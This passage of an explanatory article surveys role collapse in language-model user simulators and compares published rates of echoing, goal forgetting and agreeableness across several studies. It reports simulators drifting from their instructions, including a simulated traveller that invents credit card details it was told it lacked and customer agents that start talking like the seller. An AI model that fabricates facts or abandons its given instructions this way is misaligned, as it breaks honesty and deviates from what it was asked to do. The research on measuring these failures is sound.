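# Role collapse in language-model user simulators over long dialogues

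## What is a simulated user, and what counts as losing its role?

A user simulator, or simulated user, is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with another AI system. Researchers use simulators mostly to test chat assistants over many turns, where a turn is one message by one speaker. The simulator plays a customer, a student or a worried patient, a second model, called the tested model, answers as it would answer the public, and the researchers score the transcript. Over a long conversation, the simulator often stops behaving like the user it plays. It may start giving advice, drop its complaint as soon as the assistant is friendly, or say goodbye with its problem unsolved. Role collapse is the general name for such a departure from the assigned role during a conversation.

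Researchers need a second model to play the user because a conversation does not fit the usual test format of fixed questions with known answers. What a user writes in the fifth message depends on what the assistant wrote in the fourth. In a recorded dialogue, once the tested model's reply differs from the recorded one, the next user message responds to a reply the model never gave. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) draws this contrast between static dialogue datasets and simulators. Human testers do adapt, but Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a framework for generating dialogues between two models, note that collecting human conversations at scale is expensive, raises privacy problems, and makes it difficult to cover diverse people and situations. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses a partial compromise in five of its domains, including health and finance. Conversations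 for a given task start from the same opening question and saved first reply, then the simulator responds to whatever the tested model writes.

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that produces the message uₜ at turn t with probability P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and Ψ is the context of the person it plays, such as demographics, knowledge and personal circumstances. In these terms, when a simulator's role collapses, its messages still follow smoothly from Cₜ₋₁ but no longer fit Ψ.

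### What the simulator receives

Most simulators are prompted simulators, which are ordinary assistant models that receive Ψ as written instructions. These instructions are usually in the system prompt, a block of text placed before the first message. They name a role and a goal, often add a persona, and give a rule for stopping. A trained simulator is a model whose weights researchers have adjusted so that it writes like a user. One example is UserLM-8b, trained on real conversations (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025, *Flipping the Dialogue*).

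The retail prompt in *PORA* (2026) is typical. It gives the simulator the role of a customer contacting a service representative, with a goal taken from a scenario. The simulator may not invent facts outside the scenario, and it should paraphrase the scenario instead of copying it and reveal its information gradually. Special markers end the conversation when the customer has reached the goal, the representative has transferred the customer, or the scenario holds too little information to continue.

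Designers must choose how much of the user's goal to write down. Naous and colleagues found in early trials that a simulator with no stated intent was hard to steer towards a task, while one with a full specification just repeated it, so they settled on a short summary of what the user wants. Personas vary even more. Ni and colleagues distinguish an average user with no stated traits, a persona built from attributes, role play of a particular real or fictional figure, and imitation of one individual from that person's own chat logs. Luo and Laban build their personas by sampling an age, an occupation, a city, a topic, an emotional state and a manner of speaking, and then have a model reject implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension. To decide when to stop, they have a separate model read the last few messages and judge whether the conversation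 has reached a natural end.

Recent prompts also show which failures their designers expect. The simulator prompt in *MemAudit* (2026) asks for replies as a specific person would write them, "not as a helpful, polite ideal user", and the one in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) forbids breaking character. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who grow emotionally attached to them, the simulator has to check each draft message for signs that its character has backed off, and revise the message if it finds any.

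### Whose words are whose

A prompted simulator has been through post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. Naous and colleagues say this training aims to produce exhaustive, well-structured responses without ambiguity or grammatical errors. Real users, however, put in only partial effort, phrase things in their own way and refine their requests as they go.

The model's input must also show which earlier messages are its own, because the model reads one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, has no built-in handling of speakers. A fixed format called a chat template marks each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the use of the same labels both in training and afterwards, and Hugging Face's *Transformers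 documentation* warns that the wrong markers would make a model drastically worse.

This creates a problem when both speakers are assistant models, since each one writes its turns under the label "assistant". Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* illustrates templates with a three-message chat made up of a greeting, an offer of help, and a request for a new pair of shoes. If a simulator wrote the greeting and the request, the two models would need opposite labels for the same conversation.

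| Message | Written by | Label in the tested model's input | Label in the simulator's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | simulator | user | assistant |
| Offer of help | tested model | assistant | user |
| Request for shoes | simulator | user | assistant |

The swap puts each model's own words under the label that post-training reserved for its output. Without it, the simulator's input would label the offer of help as the simulator's own message, and the most likely continuation would be more help. Software for testing agents therefore handles the swap explicitly. For instance, the simulator code in LangWatch's *Module scenario.user_simulator_agent* imports a function called reverse_roles. Other designs avoid using the template's labels for the conversation history. The simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) receive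 the past conversation as text divided by the words "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:", and Luo and Laban relabel every past message as SELF or PARTNER, relative to the model about to write.

Even when the roles are swapped correctly, the simulator has to complain, hesitate and ask for favours in the assistant turn, where post-training taught it to be helpful.

### Early reports from CAMEL

Reports of swapped roles go back at least to *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), in which one copy of gpt-3.5-turbo instructed another. Li and colleagues wanted to replace the human who normally steers a model through a complex task, not to test assistants. In one example, an "AI user" playing a stock trader gives instructions, one at a time, to an "AI assistant" playing a Python programmer, and the pair builds a trading bot. They generated 25,000 such conversations from 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles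 and 10 tasks for each pairing.

Li and colleagues put the line "Never flip roles!" in both models' system prompts because, in some conversations, the assistant suddenly started giving instructions and the user followed them. They add that questions from the assistant can contribute to this reversal. Some pairs also kept thanking each other or saying goodbye without end, sometimes even after the models had identified the loop. To address these problems, the user model has to write an end-of-task marker when the task is done, and the program stops the chat if the assistant gives an instruction, if the user gives none for three rounds, or when the chat reaches 40 messages.

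In the flips that Li and colleagues describe, the assistant model switched roles first and the simulated user went along. A simulator can evidently lose its role this way as well as by taking over its partner's job. These flips were unusually easy to spot because CAMEL's prompts fix the format of every message. *Under the Surface* (2024) counts a flip when the label "Solution:" appears in the user's message, or "Instruction:" in the assistant's, unless the message contains both. Most simulated users write free text, which has no such labels to search for.

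### Four forms of role collapse

Role collapse occurs when a simulator departs from its assigned user role during a conversation. It takes four main forms.

- The simulator turns assistant-like and does the other side's work. For example, a simulated user asks a quiz question, the assistant replies that it is unsure and asks for the answer, and the user supplies it.
- The simulator turns agreeable and gives way where its character would not. For example, a user deeply attached to a chatbot reads that real friends might help more, and promptly agrees.
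- The simulator forgets its goal, which means that it drops or replaces the aim it started with. For example, a user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", receives an offer to explore unusual instruments instead, and takes up the offer.
- The simulator ends at the wrong time. For example, a customer thanks the shop and leaves before the refund is settled, or keeps exchanging goodbyes long afterwards.

Naous and colleagues built tests around the quiz question and the song question. The *CoMPASS* prompt tries to prevent the agreeable user, and the checklist in *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a system that tests models with simulated users, includes wrapping up too early. These forms overlap, since a user who accepts a talk about instruments is also being agreeable. The difference is whether the user's aim has changed or the user has only stopped resisting. Studies draw that line in different places, so their rates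 are not directly comparable.

A simulated user can change its mind or leave early without losing its role. People do accept good arguments, and the simulator prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) lets stable beliefs and values change, but only slowly and with genuine justification. The prompt has emotions and intentions respond to the current turn, and it lets the simulated user leave abruptly when frustration peaks. A customer who gives up after three useless replies is in role, but giving up after a single vague apology would probably be out of role, depending on the persona.

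*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) uses a related term, echoing, for an agent that abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's language, viewpoint or aims. Formally, agent i echoes when its message fits its partner's identity Iⱼ better than its own identity Iᵢ. To find such cases, an LLM judge reads the whole transcript and reports whether an identity slipped, whose it was, and in which message. In the paper's hotel example, a customer agent starts to talk like the hotel and proposes a package, which the hotel agent accepts. The customer agents were negotiating for a person, not simulating users to test an assistant, and a "turn" can include several model calls and tool uses before one message comes out. The failure is the same kind as the assistant-like form above, except that the partner is a seller.

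### A collapse, turn by turn

Luo and Laban give a dialogue in which the change is easy to follow. The simulated user, which they call the client, plays a person under financial stress. Its partner, the responder, greets it at turn 0. At turn 1 the client writes that the options for investments and savings are confusing and asks how to simplify the process. At turn 2 the responder suggests starting with goals or with an amount to set aside each month.

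At turn 3 the client asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and adds that a budget might show where the money is going. A client in role might instead have named a sum or admitted that there was nothing left to set aside. Here the client treats the responder as the person with money troubles. The responder does not correct this, and at turn 4 agrees that a budget can be really helpful. By turn 13 the client is writing "You've got this" and "I'm here for you", and at turn 14 the responder says thanks.

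The client slipped out of its role in its second message, so this collapse did not need a long conversation to begin, although it deepened afterwards. The client's question about investments is missing from the later turns that Luo and Laban print, so this is also a case of goal forgetting. The collapse affects even the stopping rule, which relies on signs such as gratitude from the client, because here the responder expresses the gratitude.

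The set-up weakens the example a little, because the responder's prompt asked it to act as a human peer, keep things casual and avoid structured advice. A budgeting tip is less strange between peers than from a customer to a help desk. Turn 13 is harder to excuse, because the client is consoling somebody who never reported a problem. Luo and Laban also chose the dialogue from conversations that human annotators had already flagged, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how often it happens.

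### Two things that are not role collapse

A simulator can imitate a person poorly from its first message and never get any worse. Assistant bias is the tendency of a model trained as an assistant to stay helpful, cooperative and explanatory even when told to play a user. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 3.5 9B to write a single opening request for each of 100 tasks. An LLM judge rated the requests for brevity, informality and gradual release of information, with an average of about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. For help with flat-pack furniture, the model asked its partner to review the manual, organise the parts and guide it through each step. The test included no instruction to sound like a user, so it measured the default behaviour that a role prompt has to overcome. The low scores do not show role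 collapse, because the model wrote only opening messages.

Averages over whole transcripts cannot show whether a simulator's bias is constant or growing, but turn-by-turn measurement can. When the same model played a struggling maths student, 75.1% of its messages contained a clarification question, against 37.1% for human students, and that gap could have been there from the start or developed later. Jeong and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations, its internal numerical state while it processes text, that distinguishes the user's perspective from the assistant's. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, with the assistant's side following a recorded script, activation along that direction fell as turns accumulated. This is indirect evidence of drift on top of the initial bias, because in a separate set of conversations the activation correlated only moderately with how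 closely the simulator resembled real users (r = 0.43 overall, and 0.20 for interaction style).

Persona drift is a gradual change in a model's expressed character away from the one it was given or began with, and it can happen to either speaker. When researchers study whether an assistant grows more flattering or loses its assigned manner over a long chat, drift is what they want to measure. In the simulator, the same kind of change is a fault in the instrument. *RoleFUZZER* deals with both, since it tests whether models keep to a role specification and also runs a monitor that flags simulated users who leave their character or scenario. Luo and Laban measure drift only in the client, by asking the model the same questions about values, coping and motivation before and during the dialogue. Both speakers can also drift in the same dialogue. In the budget dialogue, the responder began as the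 listener and ended by thanking the client for its support, so a single score for the whole transcript would mix the changes in both speakers.

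## How often do simulated users start acting like the assistant?

Published rates for the assistant-like form of role collapse range from 2% to 82% of conversations. They vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers have counted different things. Some try to provoke a slip and check a single reply, while others let two models finish a conversation and check the whole transcript. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

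### When the assistant asks for the answer

Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulated user would answer its own question when the assistant asked it to. They took 2,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA and used each one as the user's opening message. For example, one question is about the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved, with the choices "beast", "ugly", "ugliness" and "satellite". GPT-4o then wrote an assistant reply that admitted uncertainty and asked the user for the answer, and the simulator wrote the next message. If that message contained one or two of the answer choices, the simulator was counted as having left its role. A message containing all the choices did not count as leaving the role, because such messages turned out to be repetitions of the question. A program can do the scoring by matching words, so no LLM judge is needed.

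| Prompted simulator | Stayed in the user role |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.20% |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 77.55% |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 63.25% |
| GPT-4o | 38.85% |

When simulating users, GPT-4o offered an answer to its own question in about three out of five conversations. Careless instructions don't explain this, since the prompts described how users write, and Naous and colleagues chose among several versions by how well each helped models predict real users' messages.

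In both model families the larger model did worse, and Naous and colleagues conclude that stronger assistants do not necessarily make better simulators. Part of the gap may arise because a small model that writes something irrelevant still passes this test, since its message contains none of the answer choices. But weakness alone does not explain the high scores, because three small models trained on real users' messages stayed in role in 91% to 98% of conversations and also did well on the other tests of how closely they resembled users.

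The word-matching rule makes mistakes in both directions. It would fail a person who replies "I thought it was beast, but I'm not sure", which is a normal human reply, and pass a simulator that apologises and offers to look into the matter, as an assistant would. Naous and colleagues give no score for real people on this test, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's 61% is ordinary guessing.

The situation is also unusual, since assistants seldom hand a quiz question back to the user. The test measures how easily a simulator switches roles when the assistant invites it to, not how often that happens in ordinary conversation. Because the test stops at the user's second message, it provides no evidence about long dialogues.

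### Newer models

There is less evidence about the successors to GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of ten tasks in which models imitate people, including a user-simulation task based on the work of Naous and colleagues. On that task, where higher is better, GPT-5.4 scored 0.575 and GPT-5-nano 0.324. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.469 as released and 0.930 after Sun and colleagues trained it to imitate people.

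These scores cover the whole task and don't measure role adherence separately, so GPT-5.4's 0.575 can't be compared with GPT-4o's 38.85%. They suggest that the weakness persisted after GPT-4o, because a far smaller model did much better with training. However, that model was trained on the same kind of task, so its lead is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.4 slips out of the user role.

Jeong and colleagues had newer models play struggling maths students in conversations of up to 15 student messages. An LLM judge rated how closely each conversation resembled a real student's, from 1 to 5. With only a basic instruction to act confused, Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 2.61, GPT 5.4 2.75 and Gemini 3 Flash 3.05. Prompts that added a profile of the individual student, the length of the real messages and a reasoning step raised GPT 5.4 to 3.59 and Gemini 3 Flash to 3.73.

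Jeong and colleagues also found that only 3.6% of messages from Qwen's simulated students showed a misunderstanding, compared with 21.5% for human students, although Qwen's students made outright mistakes slightly more often (12.7% against 9.7%). A student who rarely misunderstands anything is easy to teach, which makes the tutor look good. But the low rate of misunderstanding may be assistant bias rather than role collapse. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report how many conversations ended with the simulator doing the assistant's job, so this section has no such rate for a model released in 2026.

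### Customers who talk like the seller

Shekkizhar and colleagues had a customer agent and a seller agent negotiate over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies, without trying to induce role collapse. Each negotiation ran until the agents closed a deal or each had taken 12 turns. Each agent had its own instructions and tools, hidden from the other, and a private score to maximise. In the hotel case, the customer agent's goal was to get a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for one night at no more than $150, and it gained a point for every dollar under that limit. The hotel agent gained from higher prices and from selling extras.

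The study paired each of 22 customer configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting) with three sellers, for 66 pairings. It included more than 2,500 conversations across several domains, an average of about 38 per pairing. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for echoing.

Average echoing rates per model ranged from about 5% to 70%. The table shows rates for individual customer models and the average turn at which echoing began.

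| Customer model | Echoing in the three sales domains | Average onset (turn) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supplies | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | differs by about 43 points between domains | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet-4 | differs by about 43 points between domains | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | about 3 to 4 |
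| GPT-5 | 2–10% | about 3 to 4 |

Some models' echoing rates vary so much by domain that a single rate would mislead. GPT-4o echoed more than three times as often when playing a car buyer as when playing a buyer of industrial supplies. Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed least in the supply negotiations, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because both sides are businesses. The Llama models had low rates, below those of several larger models, which rules out a simple link between echoing and size or general ability.

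The echoing label covers slips that differ greatly in severity. In one supply negotiation, the seller replied that its catalogue had no details for the battery cells the customer wanted. The customer, OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning setting, answered "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and made a formal offer of 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. This resembles the quiz test, because the customer did the job its partner had left undone. In a hotel conversation, the customer, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave its name as John Smith, accepted a room at $140 and received confirmation. It then told "Mr. Smith" that his room was confirmed and that the hotel looked forward to welcoming him. Both conversations count equally as echoing, although o3's slip wrecked the negotiation and Gemini's came after the deal had closed.

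In all three domains, customers accounted for most of the echoing, which is relevant here because a simulated user is in the customer's role. The comparison is uneven, though, because the customers came from 22 configurations, including the worst performers, while the sellers came from only three, which Shekkizhar and colleagues describe as low in echoing. The role itself probably contributes, since two of those sellers, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, echoed at substantial rates in some domains when they played the customer. A full test would need every model to play both roles.

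#### Patients and doctors

Shekkizhar and colleagues ran the same 66 pairings on a medical consultation, which involves no bargaining. Echoing was much rarer there, appearing only with GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini-2.5 models (15–18%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30%). GPT-4o and Sonnet-4 did not echo at all. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in less than a fifth of consultations, down from around two thirds of sales conversations, but Llama-3.1-8B echoed more often than it had in sales (11.5%).

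Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles apart. They also warn that role collapse is harder to recognise in a consultation, because patients may legitimately discuss their own readings. Some cases are still clear, such as the simulated patient who told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like" when talking about its own illness.

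#### Reasoning before answering

In the sales domains, writing out intermediate reasoning before replying did very little to help simulated customers stay in role. Customers without reasoning echoed in 37.7% of conversations, compared with an average of 32.8% for customers with it. More reasoning made no difference, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. The five-point gap is also between different sets of models, since o3 always reasons and GPT-4o never does. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore compared the two modes in models that offer both, and found no meaningful reduction in echoing there either.

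### How far into the conversation it happens

Across models, echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. A turn in this study is one agent's whole step, which can include up to ten model calls before its single reply. It is not quite clear whether the average counts both speakers' messages or only one agent's. Shekkizhar and colleagues number both speakers' messages in one sequence when they define echoing, but they apply the 12-turn limit to each agent separately. Turn 7.6 could therefore be anywhere from the customer's fourth message to its eighth.

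They take the late onset as a sign that echoing grows with the length of the conversation, but the closing of the sale could also explain it. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so echoing typically began about two turns from the end, when a sale is being settled. At that point somebody has to repeat the price, confirm the booking and ask whether there is anything else, and the echoing customers took over exactly this language. If the closing of the sale triggers echoing, a longer negotiation would only postpone it.

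A study could separate these explanations by having customers haggle for 10 turns in some conversations and 30 in others, then checking whether the slip comes later when the closing does. This study limited each agent to 12 turns, so it cannot make that comparison or show what happens after 50 or 100 messages.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are exceptions to the pattern of late onset. They rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around turn 3 or 4 on average. These averages come from few conversations, so the exact turn is unreliable. Even so, a model that rarely echoes can still do so in the first few messages.

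### The partner's share

Luo and Laban give the clearest evidence that the simulator's conversation partner also affects how often roles collapse. They paired three models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, in every combination of client and responder. As in the budget dialogue described earlier, the client played a person with a problem and the responder a human peer. Two people read transcripts and marked those that contained any echoing. The table gives the average of their two rates under ordinary formatting of the conversation history.

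| Client (simulated user) | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

The client model makes the largest difference. As client, GPT-4o-mini echoed in an average of 67% of conversations across its three partners, against 26% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20% for Qwen-Plus. But a client's rate can also vary greatly with its partner. DeepSeek-V3.2 echoed in 12% of its conversations with GPT-4o-mini and 41% of those with a copy of itself. A simulator checked against one model may therefore echo at a different rate when used with another.

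Luo and Laban describe the human checking in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, annotators labelled 50 random conversations from each pairing, but according to the caption above these rates, they checked only conversations that an LLM judge had already flagged. The rates fit the main text. The human rate is higher than the judge's in eight of the nine pairings (for example, 12% against 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-4o-mini), which would be impossible if people had looked only at flagged conversations. Every human rate is also a whole percentage, as expected if two people each labelled 50 conversations.

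With samples of 50, the 41% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, and the difference between 9% and 12% is well within sampling error. The large differences between clients are too big for sampling error to explain.

"Ordinary formatting" here means a standard transcript with role labels, which Luo and Laban suspect may not match the client's own side of the conversation. When the transcript used their SELF and PARTNER labels instead, the annotators found no echoing. The echoing rates of 9% to 82% are therefore specific to these models with this format. A simulator whose software already swaps the labels correctly might echo considerably less.

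### Why the rates do not line up

GPT-4o-mini stayed in role more reliably than any other prompted simulator in the quiz test, but less reliably than any other client in Luo and Laban's dialogues. Either result alone would be misleading about the model. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect how often a simulator leaves its role.

| | Quiz test, Naous and colleagues | Negotiations, Shekkizhar and colleagues | Persona dialogues, Luo and Laban |
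|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's behaviour | asks the user to do its job | bargains for its own side | chats as a human peer |
| What counts as a slip | one or two answer choices in the user's second message | any message that fits the partner's identity | any message that fits the partner's role |
| Who decides | word matching | an LLM judge | two people |
| Conversations counted | all | only those that ended in a deal | a random 50 per pairing |

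The share of conversations in which a simulator slips into the assistant's role depends on their length, because a single slip marks the whole conversation. If a simulator has a constant 2% chance of slipping in each message, the chance of at least one slip in n messages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 messages and 40% for 25. The measured rate more than doubles even though the simulator has not become less stable. To show that simulators get worse over time, researchers would have to report the chance of a first slip at each message, among conversations that have had none so far. The average position of the first slip doesn't show this.

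Shekkizhar and colleagues counted only completed deals, which made up 93.2% of the conversations they ran. An average echo rate of 33% would rise to about 37% if every failed negotiation had contained an echo, and fall to about 31% if none had. Their choice of judge matters more, since the rate on a sample of transcripts ranged from 28% to 46% across four judge models.

The agents' tasks also differed. The customer agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study had tools and a score that made their side clear throughout. A simulated user in a test of a chat assistant usually has only a paragraph of instructions, and its partner is trying to help. It is hard to say whether these differences would raise or lower the rate.

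All these figures describe simulators running without a monitor. In *RoleFUZZER*, whose simulated users run on GPT-5-mini, the monitor mentioned earlier sends a faulty message back for rewriting up to three times, then ends the conversation if it is still faulty. These rates indicate how often such a monitor would have to intervene, but they are a poor guide to how often simulated users act like the assistant in the final transcripts.

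There is one small figure for a user simulator in an ordinary benchmark. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, CRMArena-Pro, a test of agents on business tasks, found a 5% error rate in 20 sampled conversations, where the simulated user was inconsistent or departed subtly from its persona. If this means one conversation in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 25%. CRMArena-Pro predicted that better models would solve the problem, but Shekkizhar and colleagues disagree.

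## Do simulated users stay firm and remember their goals?

A simulated user can sound like a customer throughout a conversation and still play the part badly, by settling for whatever the assistant offers or asking for the wrong thing. Agreeableness starts with something the assistant proposes, but a simulator can forget its goal without any prompting. For instance, a simulator told to return one item and exchange another might ask to return both. "Forgetting" is a loose word here, since the instructions usually stay in the model's input for the whole conversation and the model just stops acting on them.

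### A refund in store credit

Giving in and forgetting the goal can look the same in a transcript. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated customer who accepts a refund in store credit, contrary to its goal. The customer may have remembered its goal and yielded to the offer, or it may have lost track of the condition that ruled out store credit.

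Rerunning the conversation with an agent that asks how the customer would like the refund, without suggesting an option, could show whether the simulator forgot its goal or was too agreeable. If the simulator then asked for its money back, the problem would be agreeableness.

### When the assistant suggests something else

The earlier example, in which a question about a song ended in talk of unusual instruments, comes from a test by Naous and colleagues. They used 2,000 questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset as users' opening messages. GPT-4o replied to each by admitting uncertainty and offering help with something else. The simulator then wrote the user's next message, and GPT-4o judged whether the user had kept to the original request.

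| Prompted simulator | Kept to its request |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.70% |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 78.05% |
| GPT-4o | 70.95% |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 54.95% |

GPT-4o went along with the diversion in about three out of ten conversations. The smallest Llama model came last, although it had stayed in role more often than the larger one in the quiz test. Staying out of the assistant's role and resisting its suggestions therefore seem to be separate abilities.

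Naous and colleagues suspect a link to sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to please whoever they are talking to. In their account, the user steers the conversation and needs "a certain stubbornness" about what it wants, while a good assistant adapts when the conversation drifts. Post-training rewards adapting. This fits the scores of the three models trained on real users' messages, which kept to the request in 94% to 98% of conversations. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini, also an assistant model, was so much firmer than GPT-4o.

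Outright forgetting probably doesn't explain these failures, since the simulated user had asked its question only one message earlier. Prompted simulators also convey most of their goals when the assistant works on the task instead of changing the subject. In simulated conversations about coding and maths problems, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o conveyed about 85% of the information in their goals when playing the user.

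The test has weaknesses. Naous and colleagues give no score for real people, some of whom would move on if an assistant couldn't answer a trivia question. GPT-4o wrote the diversions and judged the replies, and was also one of the simulators tested. Like the quiz test, this one stops at the user's second message, so it measures a tendency present from the start rather than a change during the conversation.

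### Goals with many parts

Unlike a simulated user with only a trivia question to ask, the customers and travellers in agent benchmarks have several tasks at once, along with preferences and a personality. Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B played such a user and sorted the failures by type.

- In 33% of the failures, the simulator forgot or mixed up parts of its goal, as in the case of the return and the exchange.
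- In 23%, it contradicted a fact or constraint in its instructions.
- In 21%, it ended the conversation too early or never ended it.
- In 12%, it ran out of room before finishing its tasks.
- In 11%, it fixed on one part of the goal and neglected the rest.

These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often a conversation goes wrong. The categories also mix forgetting with agreeableness. In one example of contradiction, a simulated traveller is told that it doesn't have its credit card details, but it makes them up when the booking requires them. It ignores a fact about itself, but it also obliges the agent by providing what the agent needs to proceed.

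In a larger test, Mehri and colleagues split each user's goal into pieces, and a judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, updated the status of every piece after each exchange. Some pieces are tasks, such as booking a flight, and others are preferences or facts about the person. Others still are rules of behaviour, which they call user policies, such as "you are a private person and reveal little about yourself". The simulators talked to an agent running on GPT-4o mini for up to 10 exchanges. The table gives the share of pieces that prompted simulators fulfilled in the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents.

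| Prompted simulator | Tasks | Preferences | Facts about the person | Rules of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.0% | 91.7% | 82.0% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8% | 96.3% | 91.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.2% | 91.7% | 88.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 46.1% |

The simulators nearly always pursued their tasks, but they broke more than half of their behavioural rules, and the larger models did only slightly better. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A single breach marks a rule as broken for the rest of the conversation, whereas a task counts as fulfilled whenever the simulator completes it or the agent blocks a sufficient attempt. Over ten exchanges, the simulator therefore has ten chances to break a rule or fulfil a task. The judge was also least reliable on the rules, agreeing with human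 annotators on 72.7% of statuses, compared with 85.7% overall.

A preference counts as fulfilled once the simulated user has expressed it. A customer who asks for a refund and then settles for store credit could therefore still get full marks for that preference, so the high preference scores are weak evidence of firmness.

Another experiment helps separate forgetting from giving way. Mehri and colleagues gave the simulators an up-to-date checklist of their goal before every message, and the share of rules kept in the retail conversations rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. Even so, the best simulator broke about two rules in five. A current checklist should have prevented most breaches caused by forgetting, so the remaining ones probably have more to do with the simulators' tendency to be open and obliging, which makes it hard to play a private or difficult person.

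Simulators also forget more when they have more to remember. Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate above 95% with the original goals in MultiWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel and travel bookings. Mehri and colleagues therefore wrote 150 more complicated goals, and the same model's average fell to 72.9%. Shim, Song and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-4.1-mini in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. A cooperative simulator conveyed everything the agent needed at the first attempt in 97.8% of MultiWOZ conversations, but in 89.0% when its prompt also told it to request unavailable services and write incomplete messages.

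The judge in Mehri and colleagues' study updated every status after each exchange, but the published scores cover only the final state. They show that simulators had lost parts of their goals by the end, but not whether the losses occurred mostly late in the conversation.

### Prompting a simulator to be difficult

The obvious way to correct simulators that are too obliging is to instruct them to be difficult. Shim and colleagues compared this approach with a simulator they built to be difficult. They chose four kinds of difficult behaviour, drawn from marketing research and real conversations with chatbots: requesting unavailable services, going off topic, losing patience, and sending incomplete messages.

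Their simulator doesn't rely on one model to keep up the behaviour. To produce impatience, for example, the software raises the probability of an angry message when the agent admits a failure or takes too long after it has all the information. After the first outburst, the simulated user stays cynical until the end. The prompted version has only a description of the behaviour in its instructions.

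The agent in the comparison ran on GPT-4.1-mini and made bookings in MultiWOZ. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Simulated user | Prompted simulator | Purpose-built simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Impatient, incomplete messages | 92.4% | 80.1% |
| Off the subject, incomplete messages | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Off the subject, unavailable services | 84.6% | 86.0% |

A user prompted to be impatient and write incomplete messages gave the agent almost no more trouble than a polite one, although the prompted simulator matched the purpose-built one in the last combination. Success rates measure the simulated customer's behaviour only indirectly, and a simulator could lower them by being difficult in ways no person is. However, nine people compared conversations from the two simulators side by side and preferred the purpose-built one about 70% of the time. The success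 rates cannot show whether the prompted users began angry and softened or were mild throughout.

In Jeong and colleagues' study, Qwen 3.5 9B managed only some parts of the difficult role of a maths student when prompted to play one. Its students rarely misunderstood anything, but they asked clarification questions about twice as often as real students and expressed doubt slightly more often, in 39.4% of messages against 33.7%. The simulated students tell the tutor when they are confused, whereas real students are more often wrong without knowing it, so the tutor has to notice.

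### Comparisons with real users

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, compared simulators with people on a broader set of behaviours. They measured 19 features of the user's side of each conversation, such as message length and how often the user pushed back or used emotional language. They grouped these features into four areas and scored how closely the simulators' averages matched those of real users. The widest gaps were often in how users react to the assistant's errors. The table shows the scores for that area, with the score of a sample of real users as a ceiling.

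| Conversations | Default simulator | Match with real users | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail support | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 54.4% | 92.2% |
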